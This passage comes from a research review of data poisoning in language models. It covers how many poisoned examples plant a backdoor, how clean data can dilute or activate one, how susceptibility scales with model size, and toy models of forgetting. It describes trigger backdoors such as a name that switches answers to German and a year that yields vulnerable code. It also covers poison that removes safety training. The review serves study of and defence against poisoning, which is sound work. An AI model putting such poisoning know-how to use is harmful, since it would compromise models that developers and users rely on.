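They also found an exception to the rule that clean data makes little difference. When they doubled the clean data and kept the selected poison, the ASR fell to 0%. Each update in these runs averaged over the entire data set, so the additional clean examples halved the poison's weight. With ordinary small-batch training on the same data, individual runs still reached an ASR of up to 71%. Training settings such as batch size, learning rate and data order can change the number of poisoned examples needed.

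### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even make the poison work. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that do almost nothing on their own but create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to that trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these examples and gave it everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story.

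A model trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean number lists, which the original model had written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger name, and never with other names. Longer training does not explain this, because a model trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still never answered in German. A model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones answered in German at most 4% of the time.

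The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples paired the trigger name with obsolete bird names, and the trait was answering general questions like someone from the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples, adding 20,000 clean ones with current bird names raised the rate of such answers in Qwen3-8B from about 8% to 72%. The exact figures are doubtful because a manual check on a second model confirmed only 55.5% of the answers that the automated judge had labelled 19th-century.

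Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them calls for German. Let u be the weight that the model gives to the task and v the weight it gives to the trigger. A poisoned example contains both and has the trait, so training pushes u + v towards 1. A clean example contains only the task and lacks the trait, so it pushes u towards 0. Fine-tuning also tends to keep a model close to where it started, which the regression represents as a penalty on both weights. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the fitted weights minimise

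n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + n_c)u² + cv²

where a and c set the strength of the two penalties. (This a and c are unrelated to the ones in the simple model for k.) The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c. The task fills most of the prompt and the name is only one word, so a small adjustment to how the model treats the task has a large effect on its output. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to u and v are both zero, which gives

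(a + n_c)u = cv = n_p(1 − u − v)

and, solving for v,

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

The everyday questions in the test contain the trigger but not the task, so v is the share of the trait that appears on those questions. The table shows the weights for a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration.

| Clean examples | Weight on task (5,000 poisoned) | Weight on trigger (5,000 poisoned) | Weight on trigger (500 poisoned) |
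|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

Without clean data, the model attributes almost everything to the task, and the trigger has no effect on its own. Clean examples rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the trigger. As the number of clean examples grows, v approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), a ceiling that depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Beyond a certain point, more clean data has almost no effect, much as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

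The same equations may explain why other studies did not see clean data strengthen a backdoor. They mostly tested models on prompts that resembled the poisoned examples, which contain both the task and the trigger. The response to such prompts is u + v, which falls from 0.99 with 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data to 0.77 when 100,000 clean examples are added. An experiment with a small image classifier fits this account. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier almost always misread patched digits of those classes, with or without added clean data. Adding clean images of 0 to 4 raised its error on patched digits of the other classes, which had not been poisoned in training, from 9.8% to 60.5%.

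Clean data has to resemble the poisoned task to activate the backdoor. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers was 0%. To account for this in their regression, they multiply n_c by a similarity factor between 0 and 1. Training set size is therefore too crude a measure of how clean data affects a backdoor, since 100,000 clean examples can activate it or leave it inactive, depending on how closely they resemble the poisoned task.

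The regression is a simplified hypothesis, and some results don't fit it. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Very large amounts of clean data could weaken a backdoor that was barely working. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates of German in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean ones. The language-model experiments used only fine-tuning on two small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

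### What "constant" can mean

In fine-tuning, a "constant" poison count stays about the same when clean data is added, for a given model, training procedure, target behaviour and choice of poisoned examples. In the formula k = c × D^a / N^b, the exponent a is close to zero in the widest comparison of data set sizes, but c differs by a factor of more than ten between behaviours and models. The near-zero exponent held under particular conditions, with the poison comfortably above its threshold and the model training on ordinary small batches. Clarke and colleagues also cite an attack on human preference data, used in reinforcement learning, that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. A developer who wants to know how many poisoned examples would compromise a different model therefore has to measure that number again.

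## Do larger models learn harmful behaviour from fewer examples?

Larger models usually learn more harmful behaviour from the same poisoned data, but the effect is moderate and one family of models shows the opposite. The evidence is stronger for behaviour that needs no trigger, such as answering harmful questions, than for backdoors. This evidence is relevant to the exponent b in the formula k = c × D^a / N^b, where b is positive if larger models need fewer poisoned examples.

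### An early comparison of three sizes

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to follow written instructions, and put 100 poisoned examples in the training data. Each poisoned example was a negative text that mentioned a certain fictional character and was labelled "positive", so that the models would learn to treat any text mentioning the character as positive.

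They then tested the models on thirteen classification tasks that were absent from the training data, using negative texts that mentioned the character. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 92.8% of them, more than twice the rate of the smallest model. The 11-billion-parameter model did about the same, since an error rate that high left little room for an increase. Larger models also needed fewer passes over the data to reach a given error rate. Error rates still rose with model size when the researchers used only correctly labelled texts as poison, from 24.8% for the smallest model to 55.6% for a larger one.

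A broader attack gave the opposite result. It was meant to ruin the model's output on any task, such as translation or summarising, whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The trigger lowered the smallest model's scores by an average of 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. The poisoned examples trained the models to repeat the trigger phrase, but the models often produced a single character instead. The scores may therefore reflect how easily a model breaks down more than how well it learns a response, and a larger model could be harder to break. Neither result establishes a general trend, because the tests covered only three sizes from one model family and some repeated runs differed widely.

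### Twenty-four models and three kinds of poison

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much broader test, fine-tuning 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: three versions of Llama, two each of Gemma and Qwen, and one of Yi. All had already had safety training. Each data set contained 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned (0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%). Since the amount of data stayed the same, any difference within a series comes from the models.

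The researchers built a data set for each of three threats. The first was a malicious customer who uses a company's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training. The poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful questions, hidden among passages from books. The second was a developer's one-sided collection of news articles, with no attacker involved. Its poisoned examples were hostile commentary on Joe Biden, also mixed with book passages. The third was an attacker who plants material on the web to create a backdoor. The clean examples showed secure code for prompts that stated one year, and the poisoned examples showed code with a security flaw for prompts that stated the following year.

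After each of five passes over the data, another language model graded the fine-tuned model's answers. The scale ran from 0 to 1 for harmful answers and from −1 to 1 for political bias and the code backdoor. Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning to get a "learned score", and fitted it with a regression of the form

learned score = (constant for the series) + (constant for the poison rate) + s × log N

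The slope s measures the effect of model size within a series. The last column of the table shows the gain this implies for a model ten times larger, assuming the logarithm is natural.

| Poisoned data | s after one pass | s after five passes | Standard error after five | p-value after five | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
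| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 on a scale of −1 to 1 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 on a scale of −1 to 1 |

The effect of model size is clear for harmful answers and fairly clear for political bias, where it became statistically significant only after the fourth pass. For the code backdoor, the effect is small and uncertain. If size had no effect, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 13% of the time. The code result matters for comparison with the pretraining experiments because, of the three data sets, only the code one has a trigger.

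Bowen and colleagues call their backdoor evidence "inconclusive but suggestive", but later papers cite it without that qualification. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites them as finding that a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) adds that they found such backdoors harder to remove from larger models. Bowen and colleagues did not test removal, and took that point from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024).

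### The family that went the other way

In the Gemma 2 series, larger models learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this, and the most unusual of eight series tends to look more extreme than it is, so they pulled each series' slope towards the average. After five passes through the training data, the corrected slope for Gemma 2 was −0.141 for political bias and −0.063 for harmful answers, with at least a 96% probability in each case that the true slope was negative. For the code backdoor, the corrected slope was close to zero.

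One possible cause is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Another is that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually vulnerable, since it learned more from the poisoned data than other models of similar size. In that case, the larger versions may have no special protection that other developers could copy.

When the researchers left out Gemma 2, the size effect became statistically significant for all three data sets after every training pass except the first, when the result for the code backdoor was borderline. They chose which model family to omit after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence. Susceptibility seems to have grown with size in most of these families, but a developer can't assume that it will in a new one.

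It is also uncertain whether the trend continues at the much lower poison rates that matter in pretraining. Bowen and colleagues tested whether the size effect depended on the poison rate and got mixed results. After one pass through the training data, the effect was weaker at lower rates for both harmful answers and political bias. After further passes, it no longer depended on the rate for harmful answers and was stronger at lower rates for political bias. Their lowest rate was 0.5% of examples, thousands of times the rate at which 250 poisoned documents worked in a 13-billion-parameter model.

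The work of Halder and colleagues on general degradation gives a reason for caution here. In their law Δ ≈ C × ε^p, both C and p rose with model size when they compared models at a training length taken from an older scaling rule. The damage to a larger model relative to a smaller one is then

(C_large / C_small) × ε^(p_large − p_small)

Because the exponent is positive, this ratio shrinks as the poison rate ε falls. Poisoning could therefore damage a larger model more than a smaller one at a high rate, but equally or less at a low rate. This result concerns ordinary text prediction and may not apply to backdoors, but it shows that a trend across model sizes measured at a 1% poison rate may not hold at 0.001%.

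### Faster learning, stronger behaviour or better answers

One model can learn a backdoor faster than another without ending up with a stronger one. Speed here means how few poisoned examples, or passes over them, a model needs to reach a given ASR, and strength means its ASR at the end of training. Wan and colleagues measured speed when they counted passes, but most of the later evidence on size concerns strength. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), for example, average ASR across three attacks on coding models fine-tuned to describe computer chips rose from 78.6% to 94.2% as model size grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The paper attributes the rise to larger models' greater capacity to memorise the backdoor, but the final ASR doesn't show whether they needed fewer examples to learn it.

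Bowen and colleagues describe their result as larger models learning "more quickly", but for harmful answers it looks more like a lasting difference in how strongly models learn the behaviour. If larger models were only faster, smaller models should catch up with further training, and the slope s should shrink. It grew from 0.037 after one pass to 0.062 after two and then stayed about the same. However, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell steadily to zero over the five passes, so the smaller models may have stopped learning before they could catch up.

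Part of the difference may also come from how the grader scored the answers. It gave compliant answers to harmful questions higher scores if they were also specific and convincing. A 72-billion-parameter model will generally write a more specific answer than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, even if the poison has made both equally likely to comply. Subtracting each model's score from before fine-tuning doesn't solve this, because a model that refuses scores near zero however capable it is. The code score has a similar problem, since it rises with the quality of the vulnerable code. Counting how often each model complied would measure compliance separately from ability.

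Within a series, larger models are usually also more capable. In *Thought-Transfer*, larger reasoning models had both higher attack success and higher scores on ordinary benchmarks, so either size or capability could explain the higher attack success. Across generations, a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one, as when Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size. The regression compares models only within a series, so it cannot show whether a new, capable 8-billion-parameter model is as easy to poison as an older model of the same size or as an older model of the same ability.

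Results from OpenAI's models suggest that a model's capability can itself affect its vulnerability to poisoning. Bowen and colleagues cite an attack by Halawi and colleagues that first teaches a model a cipher and then trains it on harmful examples written in that cipher. The attack worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5, which never learned the cipher. Such poison can affect a model only if the model can read it. But greater capability didn't always mean greater susceptibility. When Bowen and colleagues tried their code backdoor on four GPT models, most did not learn it. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the highest poison rate, even though GPT-4o is more capable.

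### Sample efficiency

Wan and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues, and Souly and colleagues all suggest that sample efficiency could explain greater susceptibility in larger models. A more sample-efficient model needs fewer examples to learn the same thing. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that larger language models are more sample-efficient, which developers normally regard as an advantage. The same ability could let a model learn more from a few poisoned examples or, as Wan and colleagues propose, apply what it learned from them to other tasks.

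The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, gives a rough estimate of how much less ordinary text a larger model needs. If both exponents are 0.35, the size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^β are about equal for a Chinchilla-optimal model. If each is x, the loss above the minimum E is 2x. Making the model ten times larger divides the size term by 10^0.35, or about 2.24, which leaves 0.45x. The data term can then rise to 1.55x without changing the total loss. By this estimate, the larger model can match the smaller model's loss with 28% of the tokens.

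The formula describes average error over the whole corpus, so it may not apply to poisoned documents. A planted response to one rare phrase may be so easy to learn that small models already learn it about as efficiently as large ones. If the formula did apply, the exponent b would be about 0.55 over that tenfold range, and a larger model would need far fewer poisoned documents.

Bowen and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that safety training is easier to undo in larger models. They suggest testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour. If it is equally strong for both, sample efficiency is the better explanation. Their political-bias result slightly favours sample efficiency, because chat models don't normally refuse to discuss politicians, so the poison had less safety training to undo. The fine-tuning method could also have contributed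 to the size trend. They used the same learning rate for every model, though the best rate often varies with size, and they used LoRA, a common technique that trains only small added sets of parameters. They think updating all the parameters probably wouldn't change the result much, but they did not test this.

### Could two effects be cancelling out?

In the pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well at every model size, which is puzzling if larger models need fewer. Souly and colleagues point out that the two findings are consistent if additional clean data weakens the poison at least a little. The larger models in their study also trained on more text, so their greater sample efficiency would have lowered the number of documents needed while dilution raised it. In the formula for k, a and b would be equal and positive.

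If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs would stay constant only while developers increase model size and training data together. Training a model of the same size on much more text would give some protection, and training a larger model on the same text would make it somewhat more vulnerable.

A more recent pretraining study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), shows the same apparent balance for an attack without a trigger. The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoned text praised one company or product over a rival, and they measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to text favouring the attacker's choice than to the same text with the names swapped. They set the poison as a percentage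 of tokens, but some runs happen to contain similar absolute amounts.

| Smaller model | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards attacker's choice | Larger model | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 600,000 | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 709 million | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
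| 150 million | 6 million | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion | 5.2 million | 18.7 points |

The larger model in each pair has roughly ten times as many parameters and trained on roughly ten times as much clean text, yet the shifts are similar in three of the four pairs, and in the other the smaller model shifted more. The last two pairs are less informative because the shift levels off near 20 points. At a fixed poisoning rate of 0.001%, by contrast, the shift rises from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model also trained on 20 times as much poison, so this rise need not mean that larger models are more susceptible. After clean fine-tuning, the larger models kept a smaller share of the effect than the smaller ones. Since model size and clean data grew together here too, these results are as open to the cancellation argument as those of Souly and colleagues.

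Runs that change the amount of clean data while holding model size fixed provide a direct test, because they show a alone. If b were 0.55, as for ordinary text, a would have to be about 0.55 too, and a hundredfold increase in clean data would multiply the required poison by about 13. The fine-tuning experiments rule that out. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula search by Souly and colleagues gave

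ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the number of examples in the training set and k the number of poisoned ones. For an ASR of 80%, this works out at about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000, so a is only about 0.02. For the Pythia pretraining runs, the same search returned a formula in which data set size did not appear at all.

Those Pythia runs were short, so better pretraining evidence comes from the models trained from scratch on half and double the usual text. If a were 0.55, the models trained on four times as much text would have needed more than twice as many poisoned documents. The learning curves show no shift of that size, so the constant count cannot be the result of two large effects cancelling out.

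Small effects of model size and clean data could still be cancelling each other out. Suppose the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs rose with the amount of clean data to the power 0.2 and fell with model size to the same power. Quadrupling the clean data would then raise the number by about 32%, which three runs per setting could easily miss. Growing the model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters on the same text would lower it by almost half. The practical difference would be modest even for a heavily overtrained model such as OLMo-7B, where training on 17.5 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data would raise the number by about 77%.

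The published runs also allow one rough test of b alone, because two sets of models of different sizes trained on similar amounts of text. The 600-million-parameter models with double the usual text trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter models with half the usual text trained on 20 billion. The smaller models began producing gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the larger ones after 100 to 200. Taking the midpoints, the larger models needed a quarter fewer, which would put b at about 0.2. But the ranges overlap, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did not need even fewer documents. In fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues found similar thresholds for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. For simple backdoors, b is probably between zero and 0.3.

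The regression by Bowen and colleagues can't narrow that range, because it measures how much a model learns from a given amount of poison, while b describes how much poison a model needs. To convert one into the other, suppose the learned score also rises by t for each unit of log k, where k is the poison count. A larger model can then reach the same score with less poison, and keeping s × log N + t × log k constant gives

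k ∝ N^(−s/t)

so b equals s/t. The paper's tables give s but not t. A small s could mean a substantial saving in poison if additional poisoned examples also add little to the score.

### An experiment that would separate them

Separating a from b requires training every model size on every amount of clean data, so that N and D vary independently. For example, models with 600 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters could each train on 12 billion, 40 billion and 140 billion tokens, with the same poisoned documents throughout. Testing five poison counts between 50 and 250 would locate the threshold much more precisely than the published runs do, and running three seeds for each would show how much the threshold varies by chance.

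That makes 135 runs, but many are small. By the 6ND rule, the full set would take about 1.7 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, roughly two thirds of what the 72 original models required. The experimenters would have to choose learning rates carefully, since a rate that suits one size may slow learning at another, and the slowdown could be mistaken for an effect of size. They should also record both the poison count at which the backdoor appears and its final ASR. At least one behaviour should be harder to learn than gibberish, because models of different sizes will differ little on a backdoor they all learn easily.

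## Why might clean data fail to dilute the poison?

The leading explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. This explanation fits the backdoor results, but researchers have tested its parts only on memorized text and rare tasks, and some of that evidence counts against it.

### Updates that miss the trigger

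A very small model shows the idea. Let p be the probability that a language model writes gibberish next, and suppose that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q + rt)))

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is the model's general tendency to write gibberish, and r is the extra tendency that the trigger adds. A poisoned document raises r by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. A clean passage has t = 0, so r has no influence on the prediction and the update leaves it exactly as it was. The clean passage does lower q, which keeps the model writing normally when the trigger is absent.

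The final value of r therefore depends only on the number of poisoned documents. Suppose, for illustration, that clean text holds q at −10 and η is 0.1. The probability of gibberish after the trigger, p, passes 1% after about 54 poisoned documents, 50% after about 110 and 90% after about 212, whether a thousand or a billion clean passages lie between them. The shape of the curve doesn't depend on the values I chose. p barely moves until r has nearly offset q, and then it rises steeply. The learning curves of Souly and colleagues have a similar shape.

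Each update is averaged over one batch, so only the other passages in that batch can dilute a poisoned document. A larger corpus adds more updates without poison, but it doesn't weaken the poisoned ones. When Muhamed and colleagues instead averaged every update over the whole data set, clean data did dilute the poison.

In a real language model, the parameters that produce the trigger's effect also serve other purposes, and the trigger's tokens also occur elsewhere, so clean updates will disturb the backdoor at least a little. Whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the training set grows depends on how fast that damage builds up.

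### A toy model of forgetting

The following model is only an illustration. Each exposure to the poison adds 1 to the strength of an association, and each training step multiplies the strength by e^(−λ), where λ is the rate of forgetting. If exposures come g steps apart, the strength just after the k-th is

S = (1 − e^(−kλg)) / (1 − e^(−λg))

As k grows, the strength S levels off at 1/(1 − e^(−λg)), because each new exposure eventually only replaces what the model has forgotten since the last one. With λ = 0.0001, this limit is about 100 if exposures are 100 steps apart, but only about 10.5 if they are 1,000 steps apart.

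In a run of T steps with k evenly spaced exposures, g is T/k. As long as the model forgets little between one exposure and the next, the formula simplifies to

S ≈ k × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The table uses it to find how many exposures the association needs to reach a strength of 100, again with λ = 0.0001.

| Training steps | Average share of each exposure that survives | Exposures needed |
|---|---|---|
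| 1,000 | 95% | about 105 |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 160 |
| 100,000 | 10% | about 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | about 10,000 |

The same model produces both rival hypotheses. When forgetting is slow enough that the run is short compared with 1/λ, almost all of the poison's effect survives, and the attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples. When the run is much longer than 1/λ, the required number grows in proportion to the number of steps, which amounts to a constant poisoning rate.

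The pretraining results give a rough idea of how slowly models forget the poisoned association. Suppose the 600-million- and 13-billion-parameter models forgot at the same rate per step and used the same batch size, so that the larger one trained for almost 22 times as many steps. The required count rose by a factor of less than 2.5, which the toy model allows only if λT was below about 0.11 for the smaller run. The association would then lose at most a tenth of its strength over 12 billion tokens of clean text. If larger models forget more slowly, the smaller model could have forgotten faster than this estimate.

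### How models acquire and lose rare text

Studies of memorization have found the same pattern of gain and loss in real language models. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes inserting new facts into the training data of OLMo-7B. The probability the model assigned to a fact jumped as soon as it trained on a batch containing that fact, then declined until the next exposure. The model learned the fact by accumulating what remained of each gain.

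*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports a similar spike and decline for benchmark questions, and identifies weight decay as one cause of the forgetting. Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, by a factor of 1 − ηw, where η is the learning rate and w is the strength of the decay. Over T steps, a parameter that receives no other updates shrinks by a factor of about e^(−ηwT), which is the toy model with λ = ηw. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and w at 0.1, λ is 0.00003 and the parameter loses about a quarter of its value in 10,000 steps. So an association can fade even if training on clean text never updates the parameters that store it, although the fading slows as the learning rate falls.

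The closest test of the rare-association idea comes from Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and counted a sequence as memorized if a model that was given its first 32 tokens reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then measured how updates from other training data affect such a sequence. For a small update,

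change in loss ≈ −(sensitivity) × (size of the update) × cos θ

where sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the sequence reacts to changes in the parameters, and θ is the angle between the update and the direction that would lower that loss fastest. A negative cosine means that the other data are erasing the sequence. A cosine of zero means that they leave it alone.

The average cosine stayed close to zero through most of training for memorized sequences that occurred at most five times in the training data, but it turned negative early and kept falling for those that occurred more often. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other data constantly overwrite the frequent sequences, which is why a model has to be trained on them repeatedly, and that the rare ones occupy directions that other updates hardly affect.

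This supports the idea that clean training can leave rare material intact, but it doesn't establish whether backdoors persist. Rare sequences that the model failed to memorize also had a cosine near zero, so a lack of interference isn't enough for memorization. It is unclear which group a backdoor belongs to, because a trigger that occurs in 250 documents is well above the five-occurrence limit, yet the text around it differs each time and clean text never contradicts it. The measurements also come from simulated updates at saved checkpoints, with only 32 sequences in each group, and an average close to zero could still allow slow forgetting over 143,000 steps.

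A direct test would keep the number of poisoned documents fixed and vary how often the trigger appears in clean documents, where ordinary text follows it. If the explanation is right, each clean appearance should weaken the backdoor, and the number of poisoned documents needed to implant it should rise with the number of clean appearances. No published experiment seems to have done this in pretraining.

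### Larger models forget less

Eichin and colleagues also found, like earlier work, that larger models forget less, but they did not confirm earlier reports that larger models memorize faster. If λ falls as models grow, a larger model can retain the poison's effect over the longer gaps between poisoned documents in a larger corpus.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a reason in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained small networks on a mixture of common and rare regression tasks. In one experiment they withheld a rare task, sometimes for 1,280 steps or more, then gave the network a concentrated dose of it, keeping the task's overall frequency the same for every gap length. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each dose and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept most of what they had learned and added to it.

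Huang and colleagues propose that examples of a common task change a network only to the extent that the network still gets them wrong. A wide network has room to learn the common tasks almost completely, so their updates become weak and stop overwriting what the network has learned about a rare task. They then inserted new tasks into the pretraining of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and updates for different tasks interfered less in those models. This part of the explanation has therefore been tested in language models, but with rare tasks rather than backdoors.

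Slower forgetting in larger models could produce the partial cancellation between model size and clean data discussed earlier. It can't explain why poisoning a model of a fixed size takes about the same number of poisoned documents when the corpus doubles, because the forgetting rate λ stays the same while the gaps between poisoned documents grow.

Models may also memorize faster as training goes on. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports this effect in small models of up to about 57 million parameters. In its 12-layer models, the number of presentations needed to memorize the k-th sequence, ranked roughly by when it appeared in training, fell as k^(−0.7), so a sequence ten times further down the ranking needed about a fifth as many. If this held for backdoors, poison that arrived late in a long run would be more effective, which could offset some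 of the dilution. The Pythia runs of Souly and colleagues show no sign of this, since early and late checkpoints learned the language switch about equally fast.

### Memorization that clean data does dilute

The most direct evidence against a constant count comes from *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025). They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each between 1 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. At the same number of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from the larger corpus on nearly every test. Larger models also memorized text after fewer repetitions.

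The time since exposure mattered too. Wei and colleagues trained more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the text during only part of the run. Text from the first quarter was no longer memorized by the end, while text from the last quarter was memorized better than text spread over the whole run. If an association faded as slowly as the toy model requires for the gibberish backdoor, one learned in the first quarter would have kept at least half its strength over the remaining 75 billion tokens. The comparison is loose, because strength in the toy model is not the same as a score on a memorization test, but these texts seem to have faded faster than the backdoor could have.

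The two results may differ because the model has to retain different things. To recite a passage or recall a birthday, it must get specific tokens right in a context of common words that clean text keeps using in other ways. For a gibberish backdoor, it only has to make a crude change in behaviour after a string that clean text rarely contains. Nobody has tested this explanation by inserting both kinds of material into the same training run.

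Some facts also have a minimum frequency below which a model learns almost none of them, however long it trains. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the training tokens or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it still recalled almost nothing after training on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. Recall in this experiment therefore depended much more on the biographies' share of the training tokens than on how many times the model trained on each one.

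Gu and colleagues explain this through limited capacity. A model that can't store everything does best to store whatever reduces its average loss most for the space it takes up. A fact that comes up too rarely is worth less than a further refinement in predicting web text, so a fully trained model leaves it out. Larger models run out of valuable refinements sooner and have room for rarer facts. The theory predicts a threshold frequency of

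f ∝ 1 / M^(1+α)

where M is model size and α is the exponent with which the loss on web text falls as models grow. The predicted exponent was 1.283, and the one measured on biographies was 1.152.

A rough calculation suggests that this threshold was too low to matter in the 250-document runs. The biographies were about 100 tokens long, so at a 30% share each one appeared about once per 107 million tokens. Scaling that threshold with the measured exponent gives about one appearance per 1.3 billion tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and one per 44 billion for a 13-billion-parameter model. The 250 poisoned documents appeared once per 48 million tokens for the smaller model and once per billion for the larger, roughly 25 to 40 times as often as required. This is a long extrapolation, and backdoors differ from biographies. Still, the two findings could both hold if a model must see a piece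 of information at some minimum frequency to retain it at all, and the number of exposures determines when the model learns it above that minimum.

For a model of fixed size, the minimum number of poisoned documents would rise in proportion to the size of the corpus. A constant number would then be most likely to fail in small models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

### What theory says about trigger strength

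A recent theory links backdoors to feature learning, in which a neural network develops its own internal representation of the data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a classifier that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class (the poison fraction), moves each of those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and relabels it as the other class. The direction is the trigger, and α is the trigger strength (unrelated to the exponent α in the loss formulas). In an image, a stronger trigger would be a more visible mark. At test time, the attacker moves a point by the same distance in the same direction to try to make the classifier mislabel it.

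Without feature learning, the classifier simply adds up weighted inputs. The effect of the poison then follows in two steps:

- Training changes the weight on the trigger direction in proportion to πα, since π determines how much the poisoned points count and α how far they stand out.
- A triggered test point lies a distance α along that direction, so the trigger changes its score by an amount proportional to πα × α = πα².

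For the attack success rate to stay the same as the poison becomes rarer, πα² must stay the same, so α must grow as π^(−1/2).

Seddik and Seddik represent feature learning by adding one unit that responds to the square of a point's position along a direction suited to the poisoned data. They assume this is the trigger direction. The poison gives the unit a weight proportional to πα², and the unit's response to a triggered test point is also proportional to α², so the trigger changes the score in proportion to πα⁴. As π shrinks, the required trigger strength α therefore grows only as π^(−1/4).

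With a fixed number of poisoned examples, the poisoned fraction π falls as the data set grows, so the trigger has to be stronger. Feature learning weakens this dependence on data set size but doesn't remove it. If the data set becomes 10,000 times larger, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger without feature learning and 10 times stronger with it. Between the 12-billion- and 260-billion-token corpora, the factors would be about 4.7 and 2.2.

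Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant count in language models, but their formula doesn't produce one unless the trigger gets stronger. If k of n examples are poisoned, then π is proportional to k/n, and keeping πα⁴ the same requires

k ∝ n / α⁴

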